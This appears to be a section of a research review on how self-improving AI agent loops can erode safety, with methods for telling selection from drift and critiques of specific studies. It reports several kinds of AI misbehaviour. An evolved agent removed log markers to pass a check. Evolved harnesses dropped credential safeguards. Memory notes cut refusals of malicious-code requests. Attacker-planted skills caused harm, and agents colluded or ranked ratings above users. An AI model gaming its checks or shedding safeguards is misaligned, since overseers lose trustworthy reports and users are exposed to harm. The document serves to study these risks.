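Qwen3-30B could solve only about 5% of the ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few developers would choose it for this job. With the stronger GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap between the two groups of harnesses was only 2.5 points and could be zero. A harness's protection can also carry over to a different model. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes a loop that selected for safety, unlike the AppWorld loops, which let safeguards disappear. It used GPT-4o-mini to develop a harness that resists malicious instructions planted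 in the agent's inputs. When moved to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B without further changes, that harness cut the attack success rate from 32.1% to 0.9%.

Three runs of unmodified GEPA show that harm can also appear when every safeguard keeps its wording. GEPA rewrote the AppWorld harness to improve task success, keeping 33 of 181 valid proposals. All three final harnesses kept the original credential rules word for word, and DeepSeek misused no logins with any of them. But two had a new note format that instructed the agent to log in with the stored credentials. Qwen3-30B misused logins in 2 of 40 runs with one of these harnesses and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none in 80 with the starting harness. The seven cases came from only four or five different tasks, too few to estimate how often the problem occurs.

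### What each remedy costs and protects

A developer can test each new harness for harm, lock the safety text, or test the harness with each safeguard removed in turn. In their experiments, So and colleagues tried all three. The table compares the two testing rules with ordinary gates in the AppWorld loops that had planted deletions. Each gate was run in six loops.

| Gate | Extra harm runs | Loops that lost protection | Average margin left | Misuse with Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved |
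|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | None | 5 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Greedy, with a veto on new harm in the batch | None | 1 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Greedy, with a 120-run harm audit | 120 per new harness | 0 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Greedy, with each safeguard removed in turn | 30 per safeguard | 0 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| 5% significance test | None | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

The harm audit kept the agent safe under its own model but allowed most of the spare safeguards to be deleted. It works best when there are no spares. In a version of OpsSim where each trap had exactly one safeguard, the audit rejected all 23 harmful deletions that the greedy rule would have accepted. Subtracting a harm penalty from the score has the same limitation. Rescoring the AppWorld decisions with a heavy penalty cut the acceptance rate for deletions that left the harness unprotected from 42% to 17%, but the rate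 for masked deletions fell only from 57% to 56%.

The gate measures redundancy directly by removing each safeguard in turn. It accepts an edit only if the new harness would still be protected after losing any one of its remaining safeguards. This took about 205 extra runs per loop, close to the audit's 220, on top of the 640 task attempts the loop already needed. The gate should always keep a margin of at least 2, but it made errors with 30 runs per check, and four of the six final harnesses had a margin of 1. It also checks whether a safeguard is present, not how well its wording works, and in all three loops with free rewriting it accepted edits that weakened the matching rule.

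Freezing the safety text takes the least compute of the remedies because it needs no extra runs. In four AppWorld loops with free rewriting, the researchers restored the parent's safety text before each evaluation. The final harnesses solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, more than those of any other gate in the free-rewriting loops. Their misuse rate was zero under DeepSeek and 1.9% under Qwen3-30B. Freezing also worked best when safeguards interfered with ordinary tasks. In the three-step version of OpsSim, locking only the rule to ask the owner kept all six harnesses protected, and they still solved 95% of ordinary tasks. Testing with each safeguard removed also protected all six, but it kept three safeguards that interfered with ordinary tasks, and the success rate fell to 65%.

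However, someone has to know which text to freeze. One of the four AppWorld harnesses acquired a tip, outside the frozen section, that discouraged extra account checks. The harmful GEPA edits were also outside the credential rules. The tests need protection too. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that one self-modified agent scored highly on a check for invented tool calls by removing the log markers the check needed, despite instructions to leave them alone. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* recommends storing grading scripts and logs where the loop can read but not change them.

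Running the safeguard-removal test with the weaker model protects against a later switch to that model. When So and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-30B, the gate accepted no deletions, and the final harnesses caused no misuse under either model. For a loop that only deletes safeguards, accepting no deletions has the same effect as freezing them. The test also needs more runs as a harness gains safeguards. With 20 safeguards and 30 runs each, it takes 600 runs per candidate, and testing the removal of every possible pair would take 5,700.

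## Controls and tests that separate selection from noise

If an agent's unsafe-action rate rises over ten generations, the cause may be selection, drift, the proposer's bias or a change in the test. An experimenter can tell these apart by running several versions of the same loop, called *arms*, each with one possible cause removed.

### What each arm removes

The table shows the expected results for five control arms in the running example, with a genetic correlation of 0.3. It also assumes that each edit raises the unsafe-action rate by 0.2 points on average, so that the proposer's bias is visible.

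| Arm | What it removes | Expected rate after ten generations | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | Nothing | 16.7% | 6.3 points |
| Random parents | Selection | 12.0% | 6.3 points |
| Shuffled scores, same replacements | Selection | 12.0% | 6.3 points |
| Fresh proposals | Inheritance | 11.0% | 2.0 points |
| Frozen agent | All change in the agent | 10.0% | 0 |
| Opposite selection | Nothing (it keeps the worst scorer) | 7.3% | 6.3 points |

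In the neutral control, called random parents, the proposer works as usual but the loop picks each new parent at random. The full loop's average is 4.7 points higher than the control's, and selection caused that difference.

The subtraction is fair only if both arms replace the parent equally often. If an acceptance gate rejects half the winners, the full loop makes five replacements in ten generations while the lottery makes ten, so the lottery has twice the proposal bias and twice the drift variance. The experimenter can avoid this by shuffling the scores among the candidates and replacing the parent only in the generations when a paired run of the full loop did. In the running example, the full loop replaces the parent every generation, so the lottery and the shuffled control give the same result.

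In the fresh-proposals arm, the proposer writes all 80 candidates directly from the starting agent, and the highest-scoring one is selected. Picking the best of 80 once has a selection intensity of 2.4, compared with a total of 14.2 for picking the best of 8 ten times in a row. Selection should therefore raise the unsafe-action rate by only 0.8 points, and the proposer's bias acts once instead of ten times.

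The experimenter never changes the frozen agent and retests it whenever the other arms are tested for safety. Its measured rate should vary only by sampling error. If it varies more, something in the test or the model's server has changed. Subtracting the frozen agent's result removes such shifts without adding any drift, but it does not remove the proposer's bias.

Adding a second loop that selects in the opposite direction makes the effect easier to detect. Both loops have the same proposal bias, which cancels when they are compared, and the expected difference doubles to 9.4 points. *Size of population required for artificial selection* (Nicholas, 1980) shows that this design halves the random variation relative to the response, compared with one selected line and a control. The calculation assumes that the trait responds equally in both directions, which is doubtful for agents, because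 a loop that keeps the worst scorer may produce agents that take few unsafe actions only because they do little of anything. Adding a random-parent arm would show whether the trait moved equally far in both directions.

No arm separates the direct effect of selection from its effect on the proposer. A proposer that reads its parent's failures will see different failures in a strong parent than in a weak one, and may write different edits. Any resulting difference between arms counts as an effect of selection, which is reasonable, but the breeder's equation doesn't predict it.

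### A market in which agents go bankrupt

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes an experiment with a neutral control and ten runs in each condition. Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 arithmetic problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936) over 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

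In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each output token cost one unit. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and was replaced by an agent with a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The model that rewrote the prompts received only an instruction to vary them. Neither it nor the agents were told the payment rules.

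The neutral condition had no payments. Each round, rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced two randomly chosen agents. Pilgrim and colleagues included this condition because an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes on cooperation between language models could not separate the effects of selection from a bias in how the models rewrote strategies.

| Trait and market | Round 1 | Round 25 | Neutral control, round 25 | Adjusted p-value against the control |
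|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 67% | 0.041 |
| Accuracy, token market | 37% | 10% | 67% | 0.005 |
| Tokens per answer, accuracy market | 312 | 443 | 383 | 0.212 |
| Tokens per answer, token market | 309 | 160 | 383 | 0.002 |

Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of these four changes to selection, but not the rise in token use in the accuracy market. Although that rise was significant from the first round to the last (p = 0.016), token use also rose in the neutral runs, from 310 to 383, and the two arms did not differ clearly at the end. With only a before-and-after test, researchers would have attributed the rise to selection, when the rewriting model might have produced it on its own.

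The control also changes the estimated size of the other effects. Accuracy in the neutral runs rose from 38% to 67%. This rise wasn't significant after correction for the 12 tests in the paper (p = 0.117). If it is real, though, only about half of the 57-point gain in the accuracy market came from selection. In the token market, accuracy fell by 27 points but ended 57 points below the control, so the fall understates the effect of selection.

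The neutral runs, which served as the control, replaced two agents per round. Bankruptcies replaced almost as many in the token market (1.99) but only 0.74 in the accuracy market. If rewriting agents tends to raise accuracy, the neutral runs gained more from it than the accuracy market did, so the comparison understates the effect of selection in the accuracy market.

The payment rules explain the different rates. An agent that answers correctly with probability a gains 500a − 400 units per round on average, so it breaks even at 80% accuracy. Once most agents in the accuracy market passed that level, few went bankrupt. In the token market the break-even point is 100 tokens per answer, and the average agent still used 160 in the last round.

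Over 25 rounds, 0.74 replacements per round add up to about 0.9 of the 20-agent population, and 1.99 per round add up to about 2.5 times the population. Less than one full turnover was enough to raise accuracy from 37% to 94%. This is possible if the prompts differ widely in accuracy. For example, if 8 of the 20 agents are nearly always right and the other 12 nearly always wrong, replacing the 12 with copies of the 8 takes only 0.6 of a turnover. The same number of replacements could not produce such a large change among candidates whose unsafe-action rates differ by 2 points.

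Family trees give separate evidence of selection. The neutral runs ended with descendants of 6.7 of the 20 founders on average, close to the 6 or so expected from random copying. The accuracy market had fewer replacements, so random copying should have left descendants of about 10 founders, but the average was only 5.1. In the token market the average was 1.3, and 8 of the 10 runs ended with descendants of a single founder. Some agents evidently left far more descendants than random copying would explain, although a family tree doesn't show which of their traits was responsible.

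Accuracy fell in the token market because it is closely linked to token use. The two had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral runs, so selection didn't create the link. Prompts that evolved in the token market included instructions such as "Do not write a single word", and a model that can't write out its working does badly at long multiplication. Pilgrim and colleagues chose the task because this link was already known. Their result confirms that a correlated response can be large in a short loop, but it provides little evidence about how strongly task scores and unsafe actions are linked.

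### Comparing descendants with fresh proposals

Calling a loop "evolution" implies that later generations build on earlier ones. Li (2026) tested this in *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* by comparing an evolving loop with a series of fresh proposals. The task was to find the formula behind a set of measurements, scored by the error on data outside the range of the examples. Each method got 100 model calls for each of 75 cases (25 problems with three random seeds each).

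The median error was 0.045 with evolution and 0.049 with fresh proposals, and each arm solved 16 of the 75 cases. A third arm, which told the model to combine the best parts of several parents, had a median error of 0.200 and solved 11. Success depended mostly on the first round. In random pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful run, the successful run had the better initial proposals about 96% of the time.

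Useful terms in the formulas survived only weakly from one generation to the next. But the fresh proposals together often contained all the right terms, even when no single proposal did. Li solved 50 cases by pooling the terms and using an ordinary search program to look for the best combination. Repeating the pooling over further generations added almost nothing, and in one version the number of solved cases fell from 50 to 38.

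A second task, writing programs that pack items into as few bins as possible, gave more mixed results. On easy instances, no form of evolution clearly beat fresh proposals. On hard ones, fresh proposals used 3.91% more bins than the ideal and a loop that rewrote its best programs used 3.57% more, a difference that could be due to chance. A loop that kept a separate population and recombined it used only 3.36% more, and beat fresh proposals in all seven cases that weren't ties. Nine cases are too few to show that rewriting the best programs has no effect.

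The number of calls may not be a fair budget either, because a request to edit an existing program is longer than a request for a new one. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. A proposal in an evolving loop used about six times as many tokens as an independent one. With equal numbers of tokens, evolution outperformed independent proposals by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons and by 23–28% in the other three, all on one geometry problem. Correcting for tokens reduced evolution's average advantage only from 9% to 7%.

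Checking the winning programs mattered more. In one comparison, evolution seemed five times better than independent sampling, but its best program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. Once Oved and colleagues required programs to schedule every transaction, the advantage fell to 2%. A safety experiment needs the same check in every arm, since an agent that skips most of its task also skips most chances to act unsafely.

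Evolution can clearly outperform prompting alone on other tasks. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares ways of writing programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. All the evolutionary methods kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals.

A developer therefore has to run the fresh-proposals arm on their own task. If that arm matches the full loop's task score, the loop isn't accumulating skill, and the total selection intensity of 14.2 is a poor guide to how much selection has changed the agent. The final agent may still have become less safe through drift and the proposer's bias.

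### From the plan to the comparison of arms

Researchers should write the analysis plan before the first run. The plan should name the safety trait, the test cases, the model version, the number of runs and the one comparison that will decide the question, such as the full loop against a loop with randomly chosen parents after ten generations. It should also state how crashed runs will be handled. Li also wrote down in advance how to interpret each possible outcome.

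Choosing one main comparison matters because an agent has many safety traits. If an experimenter tests 12 independent traits at the 5% level and none has changed, there is a 46% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Pilgrim and colleagues used, corrects for this by multiplying the smallest of 12 p-values by 12, the next smallest by 11, and so on.

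Each run counts as one observation, however many agents or test cases it contains. Suppose each of two arms has ten runs, and the final agent of each run is tested on 1,000 safety cases. If the experimenter treats these as 10,000 independent cases per arm, the standard error of the difference between the arms appears to be about 0.4 points, but drift makes the true standard error about 2.9 points. Even with no selection, roughly three quarters of experiments analyzed this way would find a "significant" difference.

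One run of each method is also not enough to rank methods by task score. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tried many combinations of run and iteration counts. On one task, the method that looked worst after one run was the best when each method kept its best result from forty runs.

The main test then compares one final value per run between the two arms. A permutation test needs few assumptions. It calculates how often a random division of the runs into two groups would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. With five runs per arm there are 252 possible divisions, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. With three runs per arm there are only 20, so the smallest is 0.10, and the test can't reach the usual 5% level however large the effect.

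### Testing for drift without a control

Sometimes the only record is of a trait's value at the beginning and the end, as with fossils. Lande (1976), in *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution*, gives a test for this situation. It finds the effective population size at which drift would produce a change at least as large as the observed one 5% of the time:

N* = 1.96² × heritable variance × generations/(observed change)²

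If the loop's effective population size is larger than N*, drift alone is unlikely to explain the change. For a rise of 4.7 points in the running example, N* is 3.84 × 4 × 10/4.7², or about 7. The loop's effective size is 1, so drift could easily explain the rise. A single run would have to change by more than 12.4 points for drift alone to be an unlikely explanation.

Lande warns that a steady trend doesn't prove selection, because drift alone will occasionally produce one. The test also assumes no proposal bias, so a biased proposer can produce a change that seems too large for drift even when there is no selection. *The Neutral Divergence of Quantitative Traits* (2015), a draft textbook chapter, points out that selection may still have contributed to a change small enough for drift to explain.

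The chapter also describes a later test by Lande for several populations, which divides the variance between their final averages by the variance expected from drift. In one experiment, five populations of fruit flies lived at different temperatures for 12 years. The variance between their average wing lengths was 38 to 50 times what drift could explain, so the temperatures had probably selected for different wing lengths.

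This ratio would not reveal selection in repeated runs of the same loop, because selection pushes all of them in the same direction and barely changes their spread. It can still be used to check the assumed amount of drift. In the running example, the variance across ten runs should be about 40 squared points, and by chance the measured value will usually fall between 12 and 84. A value below this range would suggest that the proposer keeps pulling the agents back to a typical level.

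### Comparing the predicted response with the realised one

Comparing the arms shows whether selection changed the unsafe-action rate. If the experimenter also tested the rejected candidates, the Price equation can split the change into the proposer's bias and a selection term, which is the winner's rate minus the average rate of all the candidates.

The selection term includes luck. In the running example, the winner's true rate differs from the candidates' average by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, which grows to 5.9 points over ten generations. Measurement error from the 100-case safety test raises the ten-generation figure to nearly 11 points. Selection terms for parents chosen at random vary just as much but should average zero.

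The estimate is less noisy if it uses all the candidates, not just the winner. The experimenter fits a line to unsafe-action rate against score for all eight candidates in each generation, then multiplies the slope by the winner's lead in score. In the example, the slope is 0.055 and the lead is 8.5 points, so the estimate is the expected 0.47 points per generation. With 100 tasks and 100 safety cases per candidate, the total for one run has a standard error of about 6 points, and about 14 runs would be enough to detect selection's effect.

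However, this estimate only predicts what selection should do if the descendants keep the difference. To test this, the experimenter compares the prediction with the *realised response*, the actual difference between the full loop and the neutral control. A realised response well below the prediction suggests poor transmission, while one well above it suggests that the loop also selects on something unmeasured, or that the proposer writes less safe edits when it starts from better parents.

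Breeders have made this comparison with animals. Falconer (1973), in *Replicated selection for body weight in mice*, divided a strain of mice into six groups and bred three lines from each, one for high weight, one for low weight and one without selection. The heritability estimated beforehand from parents and offspring was about 50%. The *realised heritability*, which is the response divided by the selection differential, was 37%, a difference within the margin of error. A second method had predicted only 17% for females and 5.5% for males, so a prediction can fail because the estimates behind it are wrong.

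Realised heritability also varied among the six groups, from 21% to 43% over the first ten generations, and one group barely responded to selection for low weight. Falconer concluded that a single experiment of this size could be very misleading.

The geneticist William Hill had explained why in the early 1970s. Researchers often estimate the response to selection by fitting a straight line through the averages of successive generations. But drift accumulates, so a group of animals that becomes heavier by chance in the third generation tends to stay heavier in the fourth and fifth. The points can then lie close to a straight line with the wrong slope. In the mouse experiment, the standard error of the heritability was 1.4 percentage points when calculated from the fitted line, but 3.3 when calculated from the variation between groups.

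The same mistake is easy to make with a self-improvement loop, where one run's unsafe-action rate may show a convincing upward trend over generations that is only drift. Falconer adds that with a single pair of lines, one can never be sure that a change in a second trait is connected to the trait under selection. If the second trait changes in the same way in every replicate, the connection is much more secure.

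### How many runs an experiment needs

The standard formula for comparing two averages gives the number of runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, each arm needs

runs per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance between runs/(expected difference)²

In the running example, drift gives the final rates a variance of 40 squared points. The expected difference depends on the genetic correlation.

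| Genetic correlation | Expected difference between arms | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 points | 259 |
| 0.3 | 4.7 points | 29 |
| 0.5 | 7.8 points | 11 |
| 0.8 | 12.5 points | 5 |

These figures leave out test error. An ordinary t-test would also need about one more run per arm, because it has to estimate the variance from the runs.

With a single run per arm and a correlation of 0.3, the full loop would end with a higher unsafe-action rate than the control only 70% of the time. With ten runs per arm, the difference would be detected less than 40% of the time. A difference would have to be at least 5.5 points to be significant, so every significant rise would overstate the true effect of 4.7 points. Ten runs per condition were enough in the simulated market because the changes there were so large.

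Measuring the response accurately takes far more runs than detecting it. Reducing the random variation to a tenth of the expected response would take about 365 runs per arm, according to the formula in Nicholas.

Extra test cases are a poor substitute for extra runs because they reduce only test error, which is already small compared with drift. Without test error, each arm would need 29 runs. With 100 safety cases for each final agent, it needs about 37. That falls to 30 with 1,000 cases and 29 with 10,000.

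Suppose an experimenter has ten runs per arm, with 1,000 safety cases for each final agent, and can run another 180,000 attempts. Using them to test each final agent on 9,000 more cases would reduce the standard error of the difference between arms from 2.86 to 2.83 points. Using them for ten more runs per arm would reduce it to 2.0 points, if both arms score their candidates and each run takes 8,000 task attempts and 1,000 safety cases.

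The most efficient number of cases is the square root of (attempts a run takes × sampling variance of one case / drift variance). Here a run takes 8,000 attempts, a single case has a sampling variance of about 1,000 squared points, and the drift variance is 40 squared points, so the best number is √(8,000 × 1,000/40), or about 450. The best number is higher if runs take more attempts or if the agents drift less.

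Longer runs help about as much as additional ones. Because the response grows faster than drift, 15 runs of 20 generations are as informative as 29 runs of 10. But this holds only if the variation and the correlation stay constant for twice as long. Selecting in opposite directions would require only about 8 runs per arm, if the rate responds equally both ways.

All these numbers depend on the variance between runs, which the experimenter has to estimate from a pilot. According to *The Neutral Divergence of Quantitative Traits*, the true variance may be from 0.47 to 3.33 times an estimate based on ten replicates. If a pilot of ten neutral runs suggests 29 runs per arm, the experiment may therefore need anywhere from 14 to 97 per arm.

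## Judging the reports that self-improvement erodes safety

The best-known reports of safety losses in self-improving agents lack a neutral control and have far fewer than 29 runs per arm. Most compare an agent before and after it changes itself. A difference between the two can come from selection, the proposer's bias, drift, further training of the model, or stored experience that the agent later rereads. Selection requires a step that chooses among candidates, which most of these experiments don't have.

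### Further training and stored experience

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for safety losses in agents that retrain their own model, collect memories, build tools or revise their workflow. To study retraining, they tested models that had trained on self-generated tasks. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a single model alternately writes coding problems and solves them. All the self-trained models scored lower on safety benchmarks than their starting versions. The team tested two 7-billion-parameter models every 10 training steps and found that the share of safe answers declined gradually over 200 steps.

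Further training is the only plausible cause of the decline in safety, since nothing else about the models changed. But the comparison doesn't show that the self-made tasks caused it, because a model trained for 200 steps on coding problems written by people might have declined just as much.

The largest fall came from memory. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies. Without these notes, it refused 99.4% of the requests for malicious code in RedCode-Gen. With the notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights were the same in both tests, so the notes must have caused the fall. Their content may not have mattered, because any long text about coding tasks might make a model treat the next request as one more coding task. When Shao and colleagues told the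 agent to treat the notes only as references, refusals rose to 66.9%. A test with notes of the same length on a neutral subject would show how much of the fall came from what the agent had learned.

In another memory experiment, the team wrote the agents' histories by hand. For example, a service agent might see that giving refunds had earned it high ratings. None of the seven models tested did anything unsafe in the 40 cases without a history, but when given one, several leading models put past ratings ahead of the user's or the company's interests more than 60% of the time. This measures how agents respond to a misleading history, not how often they acquire one. A simulated agent that built up its own history over 100 rounds behaved safely until round 60, shortly after an unjustified refund had earned it a high rating. That was a single run with ten test questions at a time, so another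 agent might have changed much earlier or not at all.

The tool experiments don't measure change. In 25 pairs of tasks, agents could write a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second, where it might be dangerous. Eight models handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, but no agents attempted that task without the earlier tool for comparison. A further test showed a weakness that the models had from the start. Agents had to spot malicious code hidden in public software projects, and the best model refused only 7.3% of them. When told to check for safety first, the same model refused 69%.

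Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied stored experience with explicit rewards. Their agents solved maths problems by plain reasoning, which deducted 0.2 units from the reward, or with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The agents first worked on easy problems, with their past choices and rewards in the prompt, and then took a test of hard ones. With no history, a small Qwen3 model trained to use the tool used it on 57.3% of the hard problems. After five rounds of easy problems, it used the tool on 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

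On an easy problem that the agent can solve either way, skipping the tool gives it a reward of 1 instead of 0.5. On a hard problem, using the tool increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The agent therefore carried the habit of skipping the tool, which made sense on easy problems, over to problems where it reduced the reward. The rewards may not have caused this, because the history also contained several answers given without the tool, and a model may simply continue the pattern in its history. Removing the rewards but keeping the answers would test whether the rewards mattered. The version without special training also used the tool less, but its accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, which could be chance on a test of this size (the percentages are consistent with 157 problems).

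Han and colleagues also tested imitation. In a game for eight agents, an agent gained from colluding only if enough others colluded too, and everyone saw the results of each round. Over three rounds, collusion spread when two or four colluders were enough and died out when it took six or eight. Chance in the first round can matter a great deal here. With a threshold of four, agents trained against collusion started out colluding 35.7% of the time. If they decided independently, a colluding agent had a 48% chance of being joined by at least three of the other seven, so it was about as likely to gain as to lose. Experience doesn't always override training, though. In a separate bargaining game, trained agents rarely broke their assigned roles through all six rounds.

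The agents in these experiments have no descendants, so they resemble animals that learn during their lives. The breeder's equation applies only if a loop later copies an agent together with its notes.

### Failures supplied by a search or an attacker

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared each evolving agent with a fixed copy that could not change. The agents acted as personal assistants for a fictional user and had access to simulated emails, calendars, and medical and financial records. In each of 48 task sequences, the evolving agent first did ordinary work and could revise its instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. It then took safety tests, such as whether it would disclose private details that a task didn't require. Across three models, the evolved agents failed 316 of 720 tests (44%), while the fixed copies failed none.

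The zero comes from the design, because the team kept only safety tests that an unchanged agent had passed. They then rewrote each test up to five times, looking for a version that the evolved agent would fail and its twin would pass. They also favoured earlier tasks that had led to updates relevant to the intended failure. In effect, the search selected for unsafe updates, whereas an ordinary loop selects neither for nor against them. Das and colleagues compare their method to red teaming and warn that the failures may not be representative, so the 44% is not an estimate of how often evolving agents fail.

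A fairer comparison counts every version of every test that the search tried. The evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and their twins failed 833 (24%). Stopping each search after a success doesn't by itself bias this difference, because if the two agents were identical, any further comparison would have been equally likely to favour either one.

The choice of starting tests is a bigger problem. Suppose two agents each fail 20% of a large pool of cases, but not the same cases. If a researcher keeps only the cases that the first agent passes, the second will look less safe, although it isn't. Testing a third agent with an irrelevant update would show how much of the 8-point difference comes from this selection. The reported significance test also treats the test versions as independent, although they come from only 144 combinations of sequence and model.

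The paired design still helps trace how an update does harm. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when the safe default would have been to always remove them. Agents that could revise their tools failed most often, in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for agents that could revise their instructions and 37% for those that could revise their memory. Showing that a particular update caused a failure would require a twin that differs from the evolved agent only in that update, a comparison Das and colleagues leave to future work.

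*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that save procedures, called skills, for later use. In each of 25 episodes, an agent did 18 tasks, nine of which were written by an attacker. For example, a user might ask the agent to write a script that automatically sends a project's secret settings to an outside address, and to save it as the standard method. After the 18 tasks, the agent did three harmless tasks in a new session, keeping only its library of skills.

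All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills. In the new session, 19 of them retrieved such a skill and 15 caused harm. Saving, retrieving and following a skill are separate steps, and transmission could fail at any of them. For example, one method wrote very general unsafe skills for an agent that never opened them.

The harm rate in the new session averaged 13.1%. When Mao and colleagues replaced the attacker's tasks with harmless ones, the rate fell to 1.5%, so the attacker's tasks caused most of the harm. It is doubtful that the remaining 1.5% is meaningful, because it amounts to about one task per combination, and one agent had a rate of 1.3% without learning any skills.

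However, the rates were much higher in a follow-up with two of the combinations: 16% with no malicious tasks, 35% after three and 41% after nine. The rate without an attacker is therefore uncertain even within this one paper.

### Loops that choose by task score

*Your Agent May Misevolve* studies four pathways, and only its workflow experiment uses a loop that keeps the best scorer. AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, started from a single step that wrote an answer and made 20 rounds of changes, which were scored on programming problems. The best-scoring workflow refused 5.6% of the malicious requests in RedCode-Gen, compared with 36.3% for the original, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

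The winning workflow made three attempts at each request and picked one. If the attempts were independent and the last step always picked an answer over a refusal, the refusal rate would fall to 0.363³, or about 5%, close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request tend to have the same outcome, so the match is partly luck, but this one change to the workflow could explain nearly all of the fall. The running example, in which candidates differ by about 2 points, doesn't allow for such large steps.

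Selection may have favoured the change, because choosing the best of three attempts often helps with programming. But language models may also propose this approach readily whether or not it scores better. The experiment had only one run and didn't test the safety of the workflows that lost, so it can't separate the effect of selection from the proposer's bias or random drift.

The same design appears in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which resembles a breeding programme more than any other system in these reports. In its main experiments, the loop started with one coding agent and produced 80 more, one per iteration. A new agent entered the archive if it could still edit code, whatever its score. On SWE-bench, 51% of the new agents met this condition, so the archive grew to about 40 agents and never lost any. Because the agents lie on many branches, any one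 line of descent is much shorter than 80 generations.

The loop draws each parent at random, with a probability proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

The first factor is larger for agents with higher scores. It is 0.5 for an agent that solves half its tasks and 0.047 for one that solves 20%, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent. The second factor is larger for agents that the loop has rarely used as parents. Once the better agent has nine working children, its combined weight falls to 0.05, and the two agents are about equally likely to be chosen.

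Selection at each step is therefore fairly weak. If the archive's scores averaged 35%, with a standard deviation of 7 points, the chosen parents would score about 4 points above average. That is a selection intensity of a little under 0.6, compared with 1.42 in the running example, and the discount for children reduces it further. Picking the best of about 40 archived agents at the end adds one much stronger round of selection, with an intensity of about 2.2.

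A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, cost about $22,000 and raised the score from 20% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part changed. The score reached 39% when the original agent wrote all the edits, 23% without an archive, and 39.7% when the loop always chose the best scorer as parent. These versions show what might raise the task score. Only the version without an archive chose parents regardless of score, always changing the latest agent that could still edit code, so it is a rough neutral control. Comparing it with the full loop wouldn't isolate the effect of selection, though, because only the full loop keeps an archive. The team repeated the full loop three times on Polyglot, and the final scores had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points. A safety trait could vary much more between runs, because selection pushes the score up in every run but may leave the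 safety trait to drift.

No one measured a safety trait in the main Darwin Gödel Machine runs. The developers kept the agents in sandboxes with time limits, monitored the changes and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. Their own account, Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, reports that reviews found only changes aimed at better coding. Such a review would probably have passed the AFlow workflow too, since Shao and colleagues describe it as looking harmless. The agent mentioned earlier that removed the logging a test relied on came from a separate run of 150 iterations.

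### Selecting on capability and safety together

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) made safety part of the selection. It evolves *scaffolds*, arrangements of language-model agents that work on a task together, and tests them on both capability and safety.

A loop that selects for both capability and safety needs a way to compare a more capable candidate with a safer one. It can use a weighted sum of the two scores, as with the penalty for unsafe actions described earlier. Another common method in multi-objective searches is to keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on both traits.

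Suppose the running example used this second rule and the two test results were uncorrelated. The candidate with the highest task score always survives. The second-place candidate survives if it is safer than the first, which has probability 1/2, and the kth-place candidate survives if it is the safest of the top k, which has probability 1/k. On average, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8, or about 2.7, of the eight candidates survive. Weighting each place by its chance of survival gives a selection intensity of about 0.6 on each trait.

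With the 100-case safety test and complete transmission, the unsafe-action rate would then fall from 10% to about 9.3% after one generation and to between 5% and 6% after ten. The task score would rise by about 1.1 points per generation, compared with 2.6 points when selecting on the score alone. Selecting on safety alone would cut the unsafe-action rate to about 3%.

In AgentBreeder's "blue" mode, safety benchmark results improved by 79.4% on average, while capability stayed the same or improved. An average of percentage improvements can depend heavily on a few low starting scores. For example, if one scaffold improves from 10% to 25% and another from 80% to 88%, their gains are 150% and 10%, which average 80%. In the adversarial "red" mode, scaffolds with weak safety emerged while capability was being optimised.

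The two modes together suggest that capability and safety are not tightly linked in these scaffolds. If more capable scaffolds were always less safe, the blue mode would have lost some capability, and if they were always safer, the red mode could not have found scaffolds with weak safety while improving capability. A moderate correlation would still fit both results, because a search that scores both traits can select scaffolds that depart from the trend. Neither mode shows what happens to safety when a loop does not score it.

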